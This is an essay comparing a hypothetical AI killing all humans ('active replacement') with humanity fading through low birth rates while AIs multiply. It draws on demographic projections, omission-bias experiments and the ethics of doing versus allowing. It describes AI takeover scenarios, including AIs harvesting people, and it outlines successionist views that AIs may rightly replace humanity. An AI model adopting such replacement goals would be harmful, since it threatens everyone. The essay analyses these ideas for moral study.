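# Omission bias and the doing–allowing distinction in judging how AI might replace humanity

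## Two ways AI could take humanity's place

Artificial intelligence could take humanity's place in more than one way. A person, a state or an AI system might remove the human population and leave the planet to AIs. Or people might keep having too few children to replace themselves while the number of AIs grew, until no people remained. Many people would judge the removal as worse, even if both routes led to exactly the same world. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether such judgments, which treat causing harm as worse than allowing equal harm, are mistaken or morally sound.

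Two short cases are compared here. In the first, active replacement, an AI system kills all eight billion living people within a month. Afterwards AIs run the cities, multiply into the billions and lead rich, happy lives for a very long time.

In the matching case of passive succession, nobody kills anyone. Couples have two children or fewer, for their own reasons, and their descendants do the same for centuries, so each generation is smaller than the last. AIs take over the work that people leave undone, and the number of AIs grows. Governments, families and the AIs see what is happening and do nothing about it. The last human dies of old age. The remaining AIs are as numerous and as happy as those in the other case.

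In active replacement, humanity ends because humans or AIs act to remove it, and AIs take its place. In passive succession, humanity dwindles, mainly through low birth rates, while AIs grow in number and nobody acts to remove people.

Both cases resemble scenarios in the literature on AI risk. In one story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ("omnicidal" meaning that everyone dies), two AI systems win a world war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors comfortable and entertained. Once the economy no longer needs human workers, the AIs harvest the living world, including people, as material and fuel for the next generation of AIs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts sudden takeovers with newer scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and politics as AIs overtake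 human experts. Humanity could lose its influence in this way and still be large, whereas passive succession also requires that people disappear. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future shared with AIs, comes closer to passive succession when it warns that replacement could happen without open violence, through "standing by" while economic forces erode human influence.

### What else differs between the cases

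The two cases differ in at least five ways besides the one they seem to isolate, which is whether somebody acts or everybody fails to act.

| Feature | Active replacement | Passive succession |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Eight billion people die early | People die at the end of ordinary lives |
| Consent | Nobody agreed to any of it | Couples chose the size of their own families |
| Speed | A month | Most of a thousand years |
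| Intention | The killer aims to remove humanity | Nobody aims at humanity's end |
| Responsibility | One agent answers for the outcome | Billions of people each contributed a little |

The entry on consent is the weakest. A couple who stop at one child have agreed only to having one child, not to the end of the species, and they cannot consent on behalf of people who will grow up centuries later in an emptying world. Speed also matters more than it might seem to, because a slow decline, unlike a massacre, leaves dozens of generations the chance to change course.

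In other cases, these features occur separately. If astronomers could deflect an asteroid and everyone chose to ignore it, eight billion people would die early through an omission. If someone secretly made the whole world infertile, humanity would end through a deliberate act that killed no one but had no one's consent. So a person who finds active replacement worse than passive succession may be responding mainly to the killing, coercion, haste or malice rather than to the difference between acting and not acting.

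### How far low birth rates could go

Passive succession starts from an existing trend, the fall in birth rates. Demographers track it with the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run without migration. *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition of the United Nations' report, gives a world rate of 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. The UN's demographers expect the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. They put the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier.

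In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that humanity is probably below replacement fertility as of 2026, for the first time ever. They fitted a model to 236 countries and found that country-specific trends, which now drive the decline, point downward in 219 of them and are levelling off in none. They expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Part of the disagreement is about the replacement threshold. In the American Enterprise Institute's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, Fernández-Villaverde puts it nearer 2.2 children per woman for the whole world, because in poorer countries more girls die young and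 selective abortion leaves fewer women. Both camps expect decline, but they differ by a few tenths of a child on the threshold and a few decades on the timing.

It is harder to say whether low fertility would last for centuries. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) distinguish a single year's birth rate, which changes when people postpone having children, from the number of children that women born in the same period have over their lifetimes. Where that lifetime number has fallen low, it has not recovered. They argue that policies to encourage births can change the yearly rate a good deal while barely changing the lifetime number. They conclude that persistently low fertility is likely, though uncertain.

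A simple calculation shows what persistence would mean. Start with 8 billion people and let each generation be 0.6 times the size of the last. After *n* generations the population is 8 billion × 0.6ⁿ. With 30 years to a generation, it shrinks like this:

| Generations | Years | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 billion |
| 1 | 30 | 4.8 billion |
| 5 | 150 | 622 million |
| 10 | 300 | 48 million |
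| 20 | 600 | 292,000 |
| 31 | 930 | 1,061 |
| 32 | 960 | 637 |

The population falls below 1,000 after 32 generations, or about 960 years. The 1,000 cutoff is arbitrary, but some cutoff is necessary because repeatedly multiplying by 0.6 never gives exactly zero.

If replacement is 2.1 children per woman, a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to about 1.26. That is far below today's world average, but nearly a fifth of countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, have rates under 1.4, according to the United Nations.

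Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, made a more detailed projection by country and age group. They followed the UN's figures to 2100, then had every country move gradually towards a chosen fertility rate while life expectancy rose to 100. With a long-run rate of 1.2, roughly that of East Asia today, the world's population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. The halving time of 40 years is almost the same as in the simple calculation, but the dates come much later because the decline starts from a larger population and sets in slowly. The demographers are careful to say that these results show what would happen if fertility stayed low. They also warn that the method was not built for very small populations, so the last rows of the table are little more than arithmetic.

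According to their projections, about 120 billion people have been born so far, and up to about 26 billion more will be born if fertility stays below replacement. Passive succession would include those future lives, while active replacement, if it happened now, would include none of them. More people would therefore get to live under passive succession, even though both cases end in the same state.

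### Would high-fertility groups take over?

The main objection to the calculation is that it applies one ratio to everybody. Some groups have large families, and their children tend to do the same. If one such group stays above replacement while the rest of humanity shrinks, it will eventually make up nearly everyone. The Amish, a traditionalist Christian community in North America, are the usual example. An online essay, *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, gives their population as about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, a doubling roughly every 16 years. At that pace there would be eight billion Amish by about 2250.

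The objection has force even if that number is wrong. Galiani and Sosa support it in *Composition Beats Collapse* with a model of how parents pass on their traditions, calibrated to American and global data. In the model, groups that have many children and retain most of them become a larger share of the population, until the total population grows again. They find extinction unlikely even if fertility stays below replacement in every country.

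Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that a group can have higher fertility than its neighbours and still fall below replacement. They studied 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births, and found that the number of children women had by the age of 30 was falling in all but two. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, the number was falling in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but lifetime fertility fell by about a fifth in both groups between the generations born in the 1940s and the 1970s.

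Arenberg and colleagues also point out that some children leave high-fertility groups. Let *F* be the average number of daughters per woman in such a group, and *p* the share of those daughters who keep to the group's ways. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever *p* × *F* is less than 1. With 1.2 daughters per woman and 80 per cent of them staying, the product is 0.96, so the group shrinks even though its fertility is well above replacement. Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which outsiders join. Women in the low-fertility group have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility pattern, and the population as a whole still declines.

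The same inequality shows where the reply is weak. A group whose women have three daughters each shrinks only if more than two thirds of the daughters leave. Times and Seasons' *Amish and Haredi Family Sizes* (2025) points out that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) still have extremely high fertility in official figures for 2025. For humanity to fade away, these groups and any new ones like them would have to decline too at some point in the next several centuries. That could happen, but low birth rates alone are a much better reason to expect a small human population than to expect none. It would be a mistake to treat passive succession as a forecast, but the moral comparison with active replacement only requires that it be possible.

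### The terms of the dispute

Omission bias is the supposed error of judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Suppose one cyclist loosens the brakes on a rival's bicycle. Another notices that a rival's brakes are loose and keeps quiet, hoping for a fall. Both rivals break an arm. Someone who condemns the loosening more than the silence shows the pattern that psychologists have studied in experiments. The pattern is a *bias* only if the difference in blame is a mistake, and deciding that requires an argument as well as an experiment.

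The doing–allowing distinction separates causing harm from failing to prevent it. A man who drains his neighbour's pond kills the fish. If he sees the pond leaking while the neighbour is away and leaves it alone, he lets them die. Whether a person moves does not always determine whether they do harm or allow it. If the man walks away while the pond empties, he is still only allowing the fish to die. A driver who sits motionless in a rolling car, with a foot beside the brake, may well count as running someone over. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing adds the moral claim that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing equal harm.

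In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) also separates Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the later state in which no humans exist. Similarly, whether a village shop burned down or closed because its owner retired without a successor is a separate matter from what it is like to live in a village with no shop. Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity. Both say yes, but one is thinking only of the suffering and of some eight billion lives cut short. The other also counts all the people who would now never exist, who might number 500 trillion over the next ten million years, according to an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

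Active replacement and passive succession differ in Going Extinct, the process, but not in Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Someone who cares only about the process has many objections to the massacre and perhaps none to the slow decline. Someone who also cares about the state afterwards will find a loss in both, unless the flourishing AIs make up for it. "Humanity" here means *Homo sapiens*. Torres notes that some writers also count humanity's successors as human, even entirely nonbiological ones, and on that usage neither case would be human extinction.

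Four views differ on whether it is a mistake to judge active replacement as worse than passive succession and, if not, which difference between the two justifies the judgment. One view is that the judgment is omission bias, because the same loss is equally bad whether someone causes it or everyone lets it happen. Defenders of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing think the judgment is sound because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Others defend the judgment by appealing to killing, force and the lack of consent, which does not require the doctrine. The fourth view is that only the resulting world matters, so two routes to the same world are equally good or equally bad. Some who hold this view are successionists, people who think that AIs should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. All four views assume that people merely allow passive succession, which is less clear if AI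 is part of the reason people have so few children.

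## The view that judging active replacement as worse is omission bias

On this view, it is a mistake to judge active replacement worse than passive succession once the killing and the other differences between the two routes are set aside. Since 1990, psychologists have found that people tend to judge harmful actions worse than equally harmful omissions in cases involving vaccines, salad dressing and runaway trains. Those experiments were not about the end of humanity, so applying their findings to AI takes several further steps of argument.

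### Vaccines, salad dressing and a train

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine deciding whether to vaccinate a child. The child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. These details come from Baron and Ritov's (1994) later summary in *Reference points and omission bias*.

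Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 children, the death rate from the disease. Most participants set a limit well below 9. Their limits averaged about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. If a vaccine killed 6 children in 10,000, vaccinating a million children would lead to 600 deaths, while vaccinating none would lead to 1,000. Parents with a limit of 5 would refuse the vaccine, and if every parent did so, 400 more children would die.

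Participants' reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. So the reluctance seems to depend partly on the act killing people who would otherwise have lived, as active replacement does.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, also studied deliberate harm. In their best-known story, John, a club tennis player, is about to meet the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John realises that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. In two endings, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John keeps quiet, hoping it will give Ivan a stomach ache. Fifty-seven students read the endings side by side and rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral) to −100. Thirty-seven (65 per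 cent) rated the silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one did the reverse.

A second story gave nearly the same result. Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, whom she knows. She either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and in both cases they charge the innocent driver. Thirty-nine of the 57 students rated the lie worse, by an average of 28 points, and none rated the silence worse.

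Participants may have suspected that John wanted the harm more when he spoke up. Spranca and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which John is just about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. Of 36 new participants, 33 said that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 (30 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in the earlier version) still judged the recommendation worse, and nobody judged the silence worse. Spranca and colleagues point out that other changes, such as leaving out how the dinner ended, may also have lowered the figure.

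In another of their experiments, a train is rolling towards some workmen, and a mechanic can switch it to a second track. Of 32 people who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards three men than to let it continue towards three men. None thought the opposite. A medical experiment tested whether people would accept a greater risk of harm to avoid acting. An infection had a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment had a 15 per cent chance. Participants preferred not to treat the infection in 13 per cent of the comparisons. When the treatment was riskier than the infection, they preferred to treat in only 2 per cent.

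### Why Baron calls the pattern an error

Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones. By this definition, people can be biased even if they endorse their judgment after thinking it over. For example, a parent who wants their child to live but refuses a vaccine that would lower the child's risk of death has failed by their own standard, whatever they think of vaccines.

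They accept that there are usually good reasons to judge acts more harshly. People who fail to prevent harm often did not know about it, and someone who takes the trouble to cause harm probably wants it more. Condemning acts more than omissions therefore works well as a rule of thumb most of the time. The error is applying the rule when those reasons are missing. Spranca and colleagues compare this to a pupil who learns that the area of a parallelogram is base times height, and then uses the formula on a trapezoid.

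They also rely on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that acts and omissions differ mainly in how many ways there are to perform them. John has only a few ways of getting Ivan to eat the dressing and countless ways of not stopping him. That number has no obvious moral importance. In their view, the moral question is whether John could have chosen something that led to a different outcome, and in both endings he could have.

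They suspect, too, that the distinction is convenient. If only harmful acts count, people need not worry about the help they fail to give.

These points make a serious case when applied to AI. Suppose a government wants humanity to have a future. It would fight any attempt to kill its people, but it does nothing as the population halves every 40 years, because nobody is attacking. It resembles the parent who fears the vaccine more than the flu. It will lose the future it wanted, and believing that nobody is to blame for a slow decline gives everyone an excuse not to reverse it.

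The definition fits some of the experiments better than others. A parent deciding about a vaccine has a goal that the decision can defeat. Someone rating John's morality has no obvious goal that the rating could defeat, so calling the rating an error depends more on Bennett's argument. It is also disputed whether experiments can discredit a moral principle at all. Spranca and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge better overall if they always followed the distinction, though they could think of no plausible reason why this would be so.

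*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) describes the standard dilemmas of this type as ones in which following a moral rule means doing nothing, while producing the better result means acting. Someone who does nothing may be obeying a rule against causing harm or may simply prefer inaction, and the choice alone does not show which.

### Critics of the vaccine studies

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the vaccine research had not shown a general preference for inaction. They held that the wish to avoid regret led some people to oppose vaccination and others to favour it. They and other critics also objected to the method, because naming a maximum acceptable death rate is an unusual and difficult task, and some people may refuse on principle to consider any option that could kill a child. The critics also doubted that the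 pattern would appear if each person saw only one version of a story.

Prentice and Koehler's *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* raises the possibility that people instead condemn what is abnormal. Doing nothing is often normal, so a dislike of abnormal conduct can look like a dislike of action.

Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, answered these critics with a review of the literature and new data. Baron and his co-authors have also defended showing people both versions of a story, because readers who see both endings can tell that the actor wants the same thing in each, while readers who see only one may assume different intentions. The salad dressing story also doesn't require anyone to calculate with probabilities. Baron and Ritov (1994) cite a study linking the vaccine answers to attitudes outside the laboratory, in which mothers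 who showed the bias were also more resistant to the real childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

A later survey offered a simple choice to address the complaint about difficult calculations. According to Patient Care's *Making theoretical avian flu vaccine choices*, 2,399 people considered a flu with a 10 per cent risk of death and a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk. Only 48 per cent of those who imagined being the patient would take the vaccine, although it halved their chance of dying. This result is hard to attribute to an odd response scale, though it could still reflect distrust of new vaccines.

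### Replications and the size of the effect

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the salad dressing and car accident stories with 313 Americans recruited online. Each participant read only one ending of each story, which tested the critics' doubt. They measured the differences in Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. In the table, a positive number means participants gave the higher rating when the actor caused the harm by acting.

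| What participants rated | Salad dressing | Car accident |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality of the actor | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Compensation due to the victim | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Causal link between behaviour and harm | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intention to cause the harm | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Regret felt by the actor | −0.18 | −0.26 |

The first two rows show that the effect does not depend on seeing the endings side by side. However, the row on intention weakens the case for calling the effect a bias. These participants thought the actor who spoke up intended the harm more, and it is reasonable to judge stronger intent more harshly. Some of the difference in how immoral the actions were judged may come from a sensible guess about what John intended.

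Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average of *g* = 0.45 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where *g* is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen person judging the act will be harsher than a randomly chosen person judging the omission about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The ends of the interval correspond to about 54 and 71 per cent, so the effect could be anything from slight to substantial.

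The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This supports the view that judging active replacement as worse is omission bias, because people who compare the two routes are judging them, not choosing between them. But tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive findings, gave mixed results, and the true average effect may be lower than 0.45.

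### Indirect harm

Passive succession is also less direct than active replacement. Couples who have one child are not trying to end humanity, and their choices would contribute to its end only indirectly, if at all. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported in 2002 that people judge indirect harm more leniently than direct harm, even when both come from acts.

In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original study's scenarios with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans. In one, a parasite threatens a zoo's 200 species, which have died out everywhere else. The keeper can either painlessly poison the animals in which the parasite breeds, making five species extinct, or poison the parasites, knowing that the same poison will make five species extinct. Participants tended to judge poisoning the animals directly as worse,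 although the five species lost are equally valuable either way. Combining the original study with the two replications gave an effect of 0.46 for this scenario. The effect was 0.47 for the other, in which an official cheats a patient out of a liver transplant by lowering the patient's priority score or by raising everyone else's.

This effect overlaps with omission bias, which Royzman and Baron also found to be weaker when the harm is indirect, so the two can't simply be added together to predict a very large gap between active replacement and passive succession. The zoo scenario is closer to the subject than a tennis match, but its victims are animals that the keeper poisons, and nobody in it merely stands by.

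### Causation, intention and regret

Of the proposed explanations, judged causation has the best support in the original experiments. Spranca and colleagues asked participants whether John's causal role in Ivan's illness differed between the endings. Of the 26 people who judged the silence less harshly and gave clear answers, 22 said that John's role was smaller when he kept quiet and that this justified their judgment.

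People seem to discount one cause when they are aware of another. Ivan chose the dressing, so John's silence seems to matter less. People also consider what would have happened if the actor had been absent. In one story, a soldier wants to miss a radio message ordering a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way and the soldier leaves it alone, and in another, the soldier happens to be blocking the antenna and does not move. The soldier does nothing in either version, yet 14 of 27 participants thought blocking the antenna was worse. In the first version, the message would have been missed even if the soldier had been somewhere else.

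Both habits of thought are easy to apply to passive succession, which has many other causes, from the cost of housing to the wish for a career, and would continue if any one person were absent. Spranca and colleagues would reply that what would happen in a person's absence is irrelevant when that person is present and able to help. Jamison and colleagues later found a small difference in causation ratings, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because their question asked whether John *understood* that his behaviour would affect Ivan, which is closer to a question about knowledge.

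Inferred intention probably explains part of the effect when people see only one version of a story. It cannot explain all of it, because ten people judged the recommendation worse even after agreeing that John's intention was the same. But active replacement and passive succession do differ in intention, and someone who responds to that difference is not making the error Baron describes.

Regret has the least support. Earlier research suggested that people regret a bad result more when they caused it by acting. Baron and Ritov (1994) asked 62 students to compare two investors who each earned less than they could have. Forty-two thought the investor who had kept the old shares would feel better than the one who had switched. When the investors got the better of the two possible results, a majority thought the one who had switched would feel better. Jamison and colleagues expected participants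 to see John as more regretful after he recommended the dressing, but found the opposite. One explanation they suggest is that participants who condemned John also assumed he felt no remorse.

Regret may still influence people's own choices. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* (2021) examined parents' attitudes to vaccination. Parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and the researchers traced their reluctance to expecting greater blame if a vaccine caused harm. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue that psychologists should separate such choices from judgments of other people. They propose that people choose to harm by omission because others will condemn them less for it. Fear of regret or blame could then explain why a minister avoids a risky policy on births, but not why a reader with no decision to make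 finds a massacre worse than a slow decline.

### Punishment and duties to act

People may also condemn acts more than omissions because most social rules forbid acts, while few require people to step in. An economic game played for real money at Monash University in Australia tested how such norms relate to punishment. In each group of five, one player could press a red button to gain 40 units of money, which cost another player 120. Two others could undo the loss by pressing a green button, which cost them 40 in total. A bystander could then propose fines, and the victim could accept or reject them. A second version had two red-button players and one green-button player.

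Players proposed higher fines for pressing red than for failing to press green, but 78 per cent of those who proposed any fines proposed at least one for failing to press green. Afterwards, 51 per cent said it was fairer to punish the act, 30 per cent that punishing either was equally fair, and 19 per cent that it was fairer to punish the omission. The difference in fines came mainly from players who thought it fairer to punish the act.

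In a follow-up with 138 players, players rated pressing red as more of a cause of the loss than not pressing green, with averages of 5.3 and 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings did not predict the fines, but this is only weak evidence against the causal explanation, because an experiment with 23 groups could easily have missed a connection.

Norms can also affect what people regard as a cause. If plants die because nobody watered them, people blame the death more on someone who had promised to water them than on a stranger who made no promise. The gap between how people judge acts and omissions should therefore shrink when somebody has a duty to act. Suppose a government agency set up to prevent a population collapse saw one coming and kept quiet. People might condemn it almost as much as someone who caused the collapse. This is a prediction, because the game measured players' beliefs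 about fairness but did not change them.

If this explanation is correct, many people excuse passive succession because they think nobody has a duty to prevent it. They may be wrong, but their mistake would be about what people owe to humanity's future, and correcting it would take a moral argument.

### Status quo bias and existence bias

Omission bias is easy to confuse with a preference for keeping things as they are. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) describes status quo bias as the tendency to stick with an option already chosen, and reports replicating it in three of four classic scenarios. The paper also describes existence bias, the often unthinking assumption that what exists is good, and longevity bias, the same assumption about things that have lasted a long time.

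Humanity exists and has lasted a long time, so these biases could make people oppose its replacement. But people would then oppose both routes, because both end with no humans. The biases alone cannot explain why people find one route worse. Status quo bias could explain it only if people saw the falling birth rate itself as the status quo, so that letting it fall further seemed like leaving things alone.

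Omission bias and status quo bias favour different choices when keeping things as they are requires action. Baron and Ritov (1994) report that when people had to act to preserve the status quo, they tended to let it change. When both options led to something new, they still preferred the one that needed no action. If birth rates stay low, humanity will survive only if people do something about it. Status quo bias would then favour acting, while omission bias would favour letting humanity dwindle.

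### From a tennis match to humanity

The argument from these experiments to AI replacement can be set out in six steps.

1. Many people judge a harmful act as worse than a deliberate omission with the same aim and result. The experiments measured this.
2. If aim, knowledge and result are the same, the difference in judgment is a mistake. This is Baron's moral argument, which the experiments assume.
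3. People judge harm to all of humanity as they judge harm to one person or a few. This is extrapolation.
4. They judge the inaction of billions over centuries as they judge one person's silence at dinner. This is extrapolation.
5. They judge the loss of people who will never exist as they judge illness or death. This is extrapolation.
6. The same tendency therefore produces at least part of the gap between active replacement and passive succession. This is extrapolation too, and it depends on all the earlier steps.

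The evidence on the third step is mixed. In the medical experiment by Spranca and colleagues, the preference for inaction was 11 points for a physician treating one patient and 23 points for an official deciding for many, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey of 2,399 people found the opposite pattern. Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* reports that more people chose the vaccine, the lower-risk option, when they imagined deciding for a child than for themselves, and more still when they imagined setting guidelines for many patients. Responsibility for many people may therefore weaken the bias.

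The fourth step is harder to defend, even on Baron's terms. Spranca and colleagues ask whether another choice would have changed the outcome. John could have saved Ivan with one sentence, but if a couple in passive succession had a third child, humanity would still dwindle. By that standard, the killer in active replacement changes the outcome and no single couple does, so people have good reason to judge them differently. The comparison with John works only for humanity as a whole or for an agent that could have reversed the decline, such as a powerful government or an AI system.

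The fifth step conflicts with the requirement that the harms be equal, because both routes share only the loss of humanity's later future. People may show omission bias in judging that shared loss, but someone who judges the massacre worse because of the early deaths is correctly counting an additional harm.

A better test would remove these differences. In one such test, a laboratory that wants AIs to inherit the Earth secretly releases a virus that seems harmless but makes everyone infertile. A second laboratory, with the same aim, discovers that such a virus has arisen naturally. It could easily stop the virus but keeps quiet. In both cases the last humans die of old age at the same time, nobody has consented, and the laboratory could have prevented the outcome. If someone thinks the first laboratory is much worse than the second, omission bias is a plausible explanation, and the researchers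 who ran the tennis experiment would expect many people to think so.

It is uncertain how many people would find the first laboratory worse than the second. Only ten of 33 people distinguished John's recommendation from his silence when his intention was plainly the same, and the harm in that case was a stomach ache. Higher stakes might raise or lower that share. But if a large majority finds the massacre of eight billion people worse than a slow decline, and only about a third would find the first laboratory worse than the second, most of that majority must be responding to something other than the difference between acting and not acting.

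## The view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it

Baron's case against omission bias rests on the claim that the difference between causing a harm and letting it happen has no moral importance of its own. Defenders of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing deny this, and most appeal to people's rights over their own bodies.

Fiona Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, compares two cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could block it with his car, but then he would reach the hospital too late, so he drives on. In the other, the boulder is blocking Bob's only road, and he pushes it down a slope, where it kills Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder, although he survives and Victor dies either way. Woollard (2024), in *The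 Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, adds that saving two people may justify letting one person die but not killing one.

### Justification and blame

The doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act. It does not imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified failure to save someone. Quinn (1989) defends a rights-based version in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts his example of this point. People have rights against both the police and other citizens entering their homes without permission. The police can more easily have a good enough reason to enter, but when they break in without one, their conduct is, if anything, worse than an ordinary burglar's. Quinn thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how hard the right is to override.

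So the doctrine alone implies that someone would need a far stronger reason to kill humanity than to let it dwindle, but not that active replacement is worse than passive succession. If the killers have no good reason, and a government that could easily reverse the decline has no good reason for not doing so, the two could be equally blameworthy under the doctrine.

The students who rated John's behaviour before the tennis final were comparing a recommendation with a silence, neither of which had any justification. Quinn's version of the doctrine gives them no reason to rate the recommendation worse, so the 65 per cent who did so were not simply applying it. The vaccine experiments posed a question closer to the one the doctrine addresses, because parents had to decide what would justify imposing a risk on a child.

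### Rights and bodies

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) argues that people have a stricter duty not to interfere with each other than to aid each other. Foot thought there was surely something wrong with most people in rich countries for letting strangers starve, but that it would be nonsense to treat this as no different from sending the strangers poisoned food.

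Foot used the distinction to explain why people judge two similar cases differently. In one, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man for a crime and has him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it only towards five workmen or towards one. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one, but that the judge must not frame the innocent man. Foot argued that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one person to help others. She thought that even the strictest duty to help does not permit this, since parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

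Active replacement violates the negative rights of eight billion people, whereas passive succession violates at most a right to aid. It is hard to say whose right that would be, because living people do not need rescuing and merely possible people do not exist to claim it. But Foot did not excuse every omission. She held that someone who starves a child to death is as much a murderer as someone who poisons one. She also imagined people refusing food to a beggar because they want a body for medical research, and thought we would be inclined to see this as violating a negative duty. By that reasoning, the laboratory that lets a natural infertility virus spread because it wants AIs to inherit the Earth has little more justification than the laboratory that releases one.

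Quinn begins his explanation of why negative rights are stronger than positive ones with a person trapped on a road. If others may run him over whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, his own wishes don't determine what may be done to him. His body then "seems rather to belong to the human community", which may use it however does the most good. An AI system that killed people because the world would be happier afterwards would be treating their bodies in this way. In the story where AIs harvest people as material for the next generation of machines, the AIs would be doing so literally.

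Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002), called Quinn's argument "a funny sort of defense". She argued that Quinn shows that people need some rights that the general good cannot override, but not why these should be negative rights. Giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also give everyone some say. That choice would be arbitrary, but she argued that Quinn had not identified anything about negative rights that made his choice less arbitrary.

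Woollard tries to justify the distinction by appealing to what it means for something to belong to someone. If a car belongs to someone, other people normally may not damage it or take it without permission, and the owner normally does not have to lend it out whenever someone else would get more good from it. It doesn't follow that other people must look after the car. Similarly, a neighbour with a spare umbrella who lets you get soaked has not overridden your authority over your body. Belonging therefore requires protection from two kinds of intrusion, which Woollard calls causal and normative imposition. In causal imposition, someone's behaviour intrudes on what is yours and harms it. In normative imposition, someone else's need obliges you to put your body or belongings at their service. A rule against doing harm protects people from the first, and permission to allow harm protects them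 from the second, whereas a rule giving priority to the upper half of the body would protect them from neither.

Both halves of this account apply to the end of humanity. The massacre is a causal imposition on everyone it kills. The infertility virus kills nobody, but it is also a causal imposition because it changes people's bodies without their permission. The other half applies to passive succession. A duty to keep the species going would require couples to conceive, carry and raise children they did not want, and it is hard to think of a more invasive demand on a person's body. Woollard regards authority over one's body as much more important than authority over other resources, so a government's permission to keep its money while the population shrinks is weaker than a couple's permission to stop at one child.

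A critic could reply that bodies might belong to people in some weaker sense that treats doing and allowing alike. Woollard answers that such a rule would give each person some authority over everyone else's body. If nobody may let harm come to my body, other people must use theirs to protect it, and I must do the same for them, so none of us is free to use our own. This is a good answer to Howard-Snyder, but as Woollard acknowledges, it shows only what follows if people's bodies belong to them. A fuller theory would have to explain why they do. Someone who thinks that bodies are ultimately a common resource can still reject the doctrine, though few people could accept that view of their own body.

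Her account also limits how far the doctrine protects humanity as a species. It is wrong to kill one person to save several others from being killed, but permissible to destroy one rare tree to save several others, because a tree has no authority over itself that would forbid this. A species has no such authority either. The doctrine would then strongly protect each living human, but give *Homo sapiens* as such only the protection a rare tree has. Destroying the species would be harder to justify than letting it disappear, since avoiding its destruction demands less of people than preserving it, but a large enough good could justify either.

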